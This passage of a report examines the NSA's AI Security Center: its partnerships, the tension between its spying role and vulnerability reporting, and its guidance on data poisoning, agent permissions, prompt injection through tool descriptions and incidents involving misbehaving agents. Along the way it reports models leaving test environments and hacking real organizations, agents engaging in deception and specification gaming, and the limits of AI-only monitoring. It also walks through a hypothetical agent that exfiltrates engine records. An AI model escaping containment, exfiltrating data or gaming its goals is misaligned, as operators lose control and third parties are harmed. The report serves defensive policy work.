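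Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, while Anthropic and the Trump administration were in a dispute over export controls. The administration has since lifted the restrictions. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, but this requirement would not have helped here because the restrictions came from the government.

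The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year, with testing and sharing threat intelligence as possible grounds. The center could therefore, in principle, keep exchanging warnings with a company that the Pentagon was trying to remove from its supply chain, though the company might not speak freely to the NSA. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the other contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

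### Universities, national laboratories and allies

Much less is on record about partnerships outside industry. The center's page invites interest from universities and national laboratories, and the Collaboration Center has an academic outreach program. But the NSA describes that program as a way to recruit, train and retain cybersecurity professionals, and it does not give researchers access to models. The Senate's proposed test bed would give them that access if Congress approves it.

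The national laboratories have a clearer way to take part, because the Energy Department oversees most of them and the energy secretary shares responsibility for the partnerships under section 4(c). A laboratory could host the joint research that companies cannot do alone. The memorandum's other main task for the department is to develop ways of using AI in national security missions, rather than ways of securing it.

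The center's stated aims include countering vulnerabilities that affect "our nation and our allies". The closest of these allies are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. On 22 June 2026, the NSA published a statement in which the heads of the five countries' cybersecurity agencies warned that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and called for swift action. The center has written security guidance with allied agencies.

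It is harder to tell how much the allies share about particular attacks. The September advisory calls for sharing information about distillation with allied nations, but all three agencies that issued it are American. NSPM-11 assigns the secretary of state to engage allies on threatening foreign AI, in consultation with the director of national intelligence. That provision does not mention the center.

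### The trouble with trusting the NSA

The NSA breaks into computers as part of its work, so when a company reports a weakness to it, the agency might want to use that weakness before anyone repairs it. Even after a repair, the information could be valuable, because a technique that tricks one AI model often works on others, including foreign ones. If the NSA used the information this way, the company would have helped an American spying operation, and its overseas customers might not care that the help was unintentional.

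Walter insisted in 2024 that the Collaboration Center's work with companies played no part in offensive cyber operations, though a company has no obvious way to check this. She also rejected the idea that cooperating makes a company a target, telling The Washington Times that foreign hackers go after these companies "whether they're working with us or not". This argument is fairly convincing for the largest AI developers.

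The NSA's best reply is that its spying makes its warnings worth having, which is also the argument for housing the center there. The services for contractors already use non-public signs of malicious activity that the NSA gets partly from signals intelligence. The Collaboration Center's ordinary cybersecurity work offers an example of the benefit. Jami Wise of the NSA's China Strategy Center said in 2024 that the agency had learned that attackers were targeting one company's product. It bought one of the devices for its experts to examine, while working with four industry partners to reduce the threat.

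The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter the White House published in 2017, sets rules for deciding when the government should reveal a security flaw. Agencies submit newly discovered, non-public flaws to a board drawn from several departments, with the NSA as its secretariat. The board weighs a flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it open. The charter favors disclosure in most cases but makes exceptions for sensitive operations and agreements with partners. The charter was written with conventional hardware and software in mind. It is unclear how the board would treat a weakness that comes from a model's training, which may have no simple fix and may affect several companies' models at once.

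In December 2026, the NSA joined two other government offices in warning about encryption in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. The warning is a small piece of evidence in the NSA's favor, because the agency could have tried to keep quiet about advances that might help it read foreign communications. However, AI companies had made the discoveries, so the NSA could not have kept them secret by itself.

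Civil-liberties groups worry instead about the privacy of people who use AI. Records of suspicious accounts may include private conversations, and some of the accounts will belong to innocent users. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, and Kosiba said that humans at the NSA would always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complied with the law. But *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticized the memorandum for giving agencies few details on how to protect rights. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent. EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the legal protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons.

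The memorandum lists permitted partnerships and generally bans unlawful surveillance, but neither provision specifies what customer data a company may hand over or how long the NSA may keep it. Existing surveillance and privacy laws still apply. A company that wants to reassure its users would need to settle those terms directly with the center, and could publish them only if both sides agreed.

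## Security guidance for government systems and defense contractors

Most of the center's published work serves its third aim, developing and promoting good security practice. The NSA usually issues this advice in cybersecurity information sheets, which explain a security problem and recommend ways to reduce it. The sheets are mainly for defense contractors and people who run national security systems, but the agency posts them online for anyone to use.

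### How an information sheet comes about

One agency usually leads the drafting, and others "co-seal" the document by adding their names. The NSA's announcements give a rough idea of who did what. In May 2025, the NSA announced that the center was releasing *AI Data Security*. In December 2025, the NSA described itself only as "joining" CISA and an Australian agency in releasing principles for AI in industrial control systems. Counting every document with the NSA's name on it would overstate the center's output.

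The guidance sheets are not binding, and nobody faces a penalty for ignoring them. In April 2026 the NSA (2026) "encouraged" organizations to adopt its advice on AI agents, and in October the NSA (2026) used the stronger wording "strongly encourage" for its advice on AI incidents. Agencies can publish such advice without the public comment period that federal regulations normally require, so they can respond to a new problem within months.

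### Protecting the model and its data

The NSA joined British and other partners in publishing *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023, two months after Nakasone announced the center. The center's first information sheet, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, came out on 15 April 2024. The center wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of the other Five Eyes countries. It is for organizations that run an AI system someone else built.

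The main danger described in that sheet is an intruder who steals the model, tampers with it or uses it to get into the rest of the network. Most of the advice is ordinary computer security applied to AI models. The agencies advise buyers to get a threat model, a description of how someone might attack the system, from the developer. Buyers should inspect a model in an isolated environment before putting it on the company network, and use digital signatures or checksums to confirm that nobody has altered it. Once the model is running, they should restrict access to its weights, log its inputs and outputs, and test it again after every change.

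*AI Data Security*, published on 22 May 2025, shifted the focus to the data used to train and operate AI models. The center again led the work, this time with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers unreliable data suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and data drift, in which the world changes until the data no longer describes it. Drift can make a model dangerously wrong even if no one has altered the data.

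To deal with bad suppliers and poisoning, the agencies recommend recording where each dataset came from and who has changed it since. They also recommend hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and if an address expires, someone else can buy it and replace the content. A developer who downloads the dataset later can detect the replacement by comparing the download's hash with the original hash. Other recommendations include encryption, digital signatures, access controls, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

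A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, so a file that was already poisoned will still pass the check. Research published five months after the sheet found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, which strengthens the case for knowing where data comes from. Spot checks offer little protection, since a sample of a large dataset would probably miss all 250.

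### Limiting what an agent can do

By 2026 the guidance had turned to AI agents. The NSA announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April, and CISA announced it on 1 May. Australia's cybersecurity agency led the work, and the NSA, CISA and the other Five Eyes agencies joined it. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

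The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come first, because one compromise of an agent with too much access can lead to many others. Design and configuration risks come from setting an agent up insecurely. Behavior risks include deception and "specification gaming", in which an agent satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. Structural risks arise when agents, tools and other systems depend on one another. Accountability risks arise because it can be hard to trace why an agent did something or who was responsible.

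Their central recommendation is to introduce agents gradually. An organization should begin with low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and should not give an agent broad or unrestricted access, as TechInformed reported. It should expand the agent's freedom only while monitoring the agent, reassessing the threats, and holding a named person accountable. The drawback is that agents often save the least money on low-risk tasks.

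The NSA's May 2026 sheet on the Model Context Protocol covers the connections between AI systems and the tools and data they use. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 as a common way to make these connections. A program called a server offers the model a set of tools, such as a database search, and describes each one in ordinary language. The model uses these descriptions to choose a tool, so anyone who can alter a description can use it for prompt injection. The server may also hold passwords for the systems behind it. If it accepts requests from any agent, the passwords do little to protect those systems. The protocol's 2025 specification made authorization optional, which left much of the security to whoever set up the connection.

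### Preparing for an agent that goes too far

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), released in October, sets out ten practices for dealing with agents that misbehave without any attacker. It lists the center as an author alongside CISA and the renamed CAISI. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models had left their test environments and hacked real organizations.

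The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target.

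Two of the ten practices cover preparation. An organization should give an agent only the access its task requires, state the limits of the task in its instructions, and allow network connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. It should also discard computing environments after one use where possible, and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights. The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which rules out relying on the agent's instructions alone.

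The organization also needs a way to stop an agent quickly, a policy for responding to particular scenarios, and regular drills. It should give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents, because the victim of a stray agent may notice the problem before the agent's operator does. It should also bring in independent auditors.

The next two practices, on detection, are that operators should watch for unexpected activity and make sure that the monitoring works and is itself secure. Johnson reported that the agencies warned against relying solely on other AI systems for monitoring. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress earlier that month that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because people could not read so much data. The practical answer is probably to combine AI monitoring with human review and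 fixed technical limits, which experts also recommended to Johnson's publication.

When something goes wrong, the operator should preserve and analyze the evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. Before restarting, it should check and strengthen containment. Company executives should take part in decisions to pause or resume once they know the risks. The operator should also coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

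The NSA's announcement defines a control incident more loosely than the guidance does, as significant action with real-world impact "outside of the user's intent". An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions fits that description, but the guidance excludes it because the attacker instructed the agent. The NSA also urges all organizations that use AI to adopt the practices, while the guidance is primarily for those that train or test highly capable agents. It only "may" apply to those that deploy them, such as a defense contractor that buys an agent without training or testing it.

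Some of the practices also rest on unfinished work. Organizations are supposed to score the severity of incidents, but the agencies list severity scores as future work, so each company will need its own scale for now. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a meeting where more than 400 participants examined gaps in preparedness. The October practices build on NIST's general incident response guidelines, which NIST plans to update.

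The center's original definition of AI security and the law's phrase "counter-artificial intelligence techniques" both concern adversaries. The April 2024 sheet fits that view well because it is about protecting a valuable model from intruders. The October practices address problems that can arise without an intruder. The center can justify this work as promoting secure adoption, but it calls for a different kind of expertise, since knowledge of foreign hackers does little to help predict what an agent will do when nobody is attacking it.

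### A contractor and its maintenance records

Suppose a company repairs aircraft engines for the Air Force. It wants an AI agent to search its maintenance records, answer mechanics' questions and draft work orders.

Under *AI Data Security*, the company would start by identifying which records came from its own mechanics, the manufacturer and parts suppliers. It would then compute hashes of the records and log every later change. It would also have to check the contents, because signing a record does not correct a wrong inspection interval, and a supplier's document could contain hidden instructions for the agent. If the Air Force started using a newer engine, the company would need to remove or label old records that no longer applied.

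It would then examine the agent, following *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. Staff would verify the model's signature and test the model on an isolated network with copies of a few harmless records.

Permissions matter most at the next stage. The agent would have its own account rather than use a mechanic's, and at first it could only read non-sensitive records for one type of engine. The server connecting it to the database would offer a narrow tool for looking up a part's history, not one that could run any command. The agent could draft a work order, but a mechanic would have to approve it. Its network connection would reach only the records.

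The company would log each request, each record the agent opened, each tool it used and the name of whoever approved the result. It would store the logs where the agent could not change them. Without these logs, the company could not tell whether a bad work order came from a false record, a model error or a careless mechanic.

Suppose the agent tries to send engine records to an outside address. If the gateway blocks the message, the incident is a near-miss, and the company should still investigate. If the message gets through, staff should cut off the agent, revoke its passwords and save the logs before anyone resets the system, then look for the cause. If the agent was following hidden instructions in a supplier's file, this is a conventional attack, and the company should warn the supplier and check its other files. If nobody instructed the agent to send the records, it is a control incident.

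The company cannot wait for that answer before telling the government. Defense contracts that involve sensitive unclassified information normally require the company to report a cyber incident affecting that information within 72 hours of discovering the incident. The October practices would also have the company notify other affected parties and, where possible, the public. The company should put the agent back into use only after fixing the weakness and testing the repair, and perhaps with less access than before.

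### Two documents the government has ordered

The sheets so far focus more on using AI safely than on stopping a foreign government from stealing it. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) addressed that gap on 18 December 2025 by amending section 6504, the center's founding law, to make guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states one of the center's functions.

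The NSA director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, focusing on the particular difficulty of protecting it from theft or sabotage. The director must also identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help a hostile state if it gained access to them. The guidance must include strategies for protecting against, detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks.

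This changes the legal basis for the center's first aim. Section 6504 originally required guidance on defending against attacks but did not require the center to look for weaknesses. The director must now identify weaknesses, at least as a step toward writing guidance. Section 6601 also lets the director work with researchers and companies and give them computing resources, which is a weaker, optional version of the research test bed that Congress left out in 2024.

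Section 6601 requires the director to publish the guidance but sets no deadline. It allows publication at a classified level to whichever agencies, researchers and companies the director considers appropriate, so the director could comply without the public seeing the guidance. The NSA did not present its April or October sheet as a response to section 6601, and neither is mainly about foreign theft. The September advisory on distillation is closer, though it covers only one way of copying a model.

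Section 5(e) of NSPM-11 covers the government's own AI. It gives the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director until 3 October 2026 to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, along with guidance setting "baseline AI security practices" for national security agencies. Four White House officials must review the documents "prior to publication". The neighboring order on testing methods adds "where appropriate" to that phrase, but section 5(e) does not, which suggests the White House expects to publish the baseline.

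The October practices came out about two weeks after the deadline for the baseline, but they are a poor match for it because they are voluntary, have different authors and are mainly for AI developers. If no baseline is public, the agencies may still have met their deadline, because the memorandum gives the White House no deadline for its review.

### Which rules bind anyone

Section 6601 requires the NSA director to write guidance but does not require anyone to follow it. Section 5(e) likewise places requirements only on those drafting the baseline. The baseline could have more force for government agencies because the NSA director is to work on it as National Manager, the official responsible for the security of national security systems. A 2022 presidential memorandum gave the National Manager power to issue binding directives to the agencies that run those systems. Whether the baseline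 becomes mandatory will depend on how the government issues it.

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 is more clearly meant to produce rules. It gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems, 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in them. That policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements". EPIC noted that Biden's rescinded framework had also required agencies to follow minimum risk management practices.

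Contracts are the most likely way for this advice to become a requirement for defense companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* predicts that section 5 of NSPM-11 will affect what national security agencies demand when they buy AI. Contractors that handle sensitive defense information already have to follow NIST's general security requirements, which include limiting access and keeping logs. The engine company would therefore have to do some of what the sheets recommend even if it had never read them. But those requirements were not written for AI, and they would not make the company trace the origin of a model's training data or introduce an agent gradually.

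Companies outside defense have fewer duties. In 2022, Congress ordered critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents, but the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For an AI developer without a relevant contract, the October request to notify the government is mostly voluntary, although state law or other rules may apply.

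There is little evidence about whether organizations follow the sheets. The NSA's announcements give no adoption figures, and its free scans of contractors' internet-facing equipment would not reveal what an agent can do inside a company. The limited evidence from AI developers is discouraging. Johnson reported that, according to cybersecurity experts, the test environments involved in the summer's incidents lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. Detailed federal advice on test environments did not exist at the time. But limiting access and monitoring activity were standard security advice long before the center existed, and some of the world's most capable AI companies had still not done enough of either.
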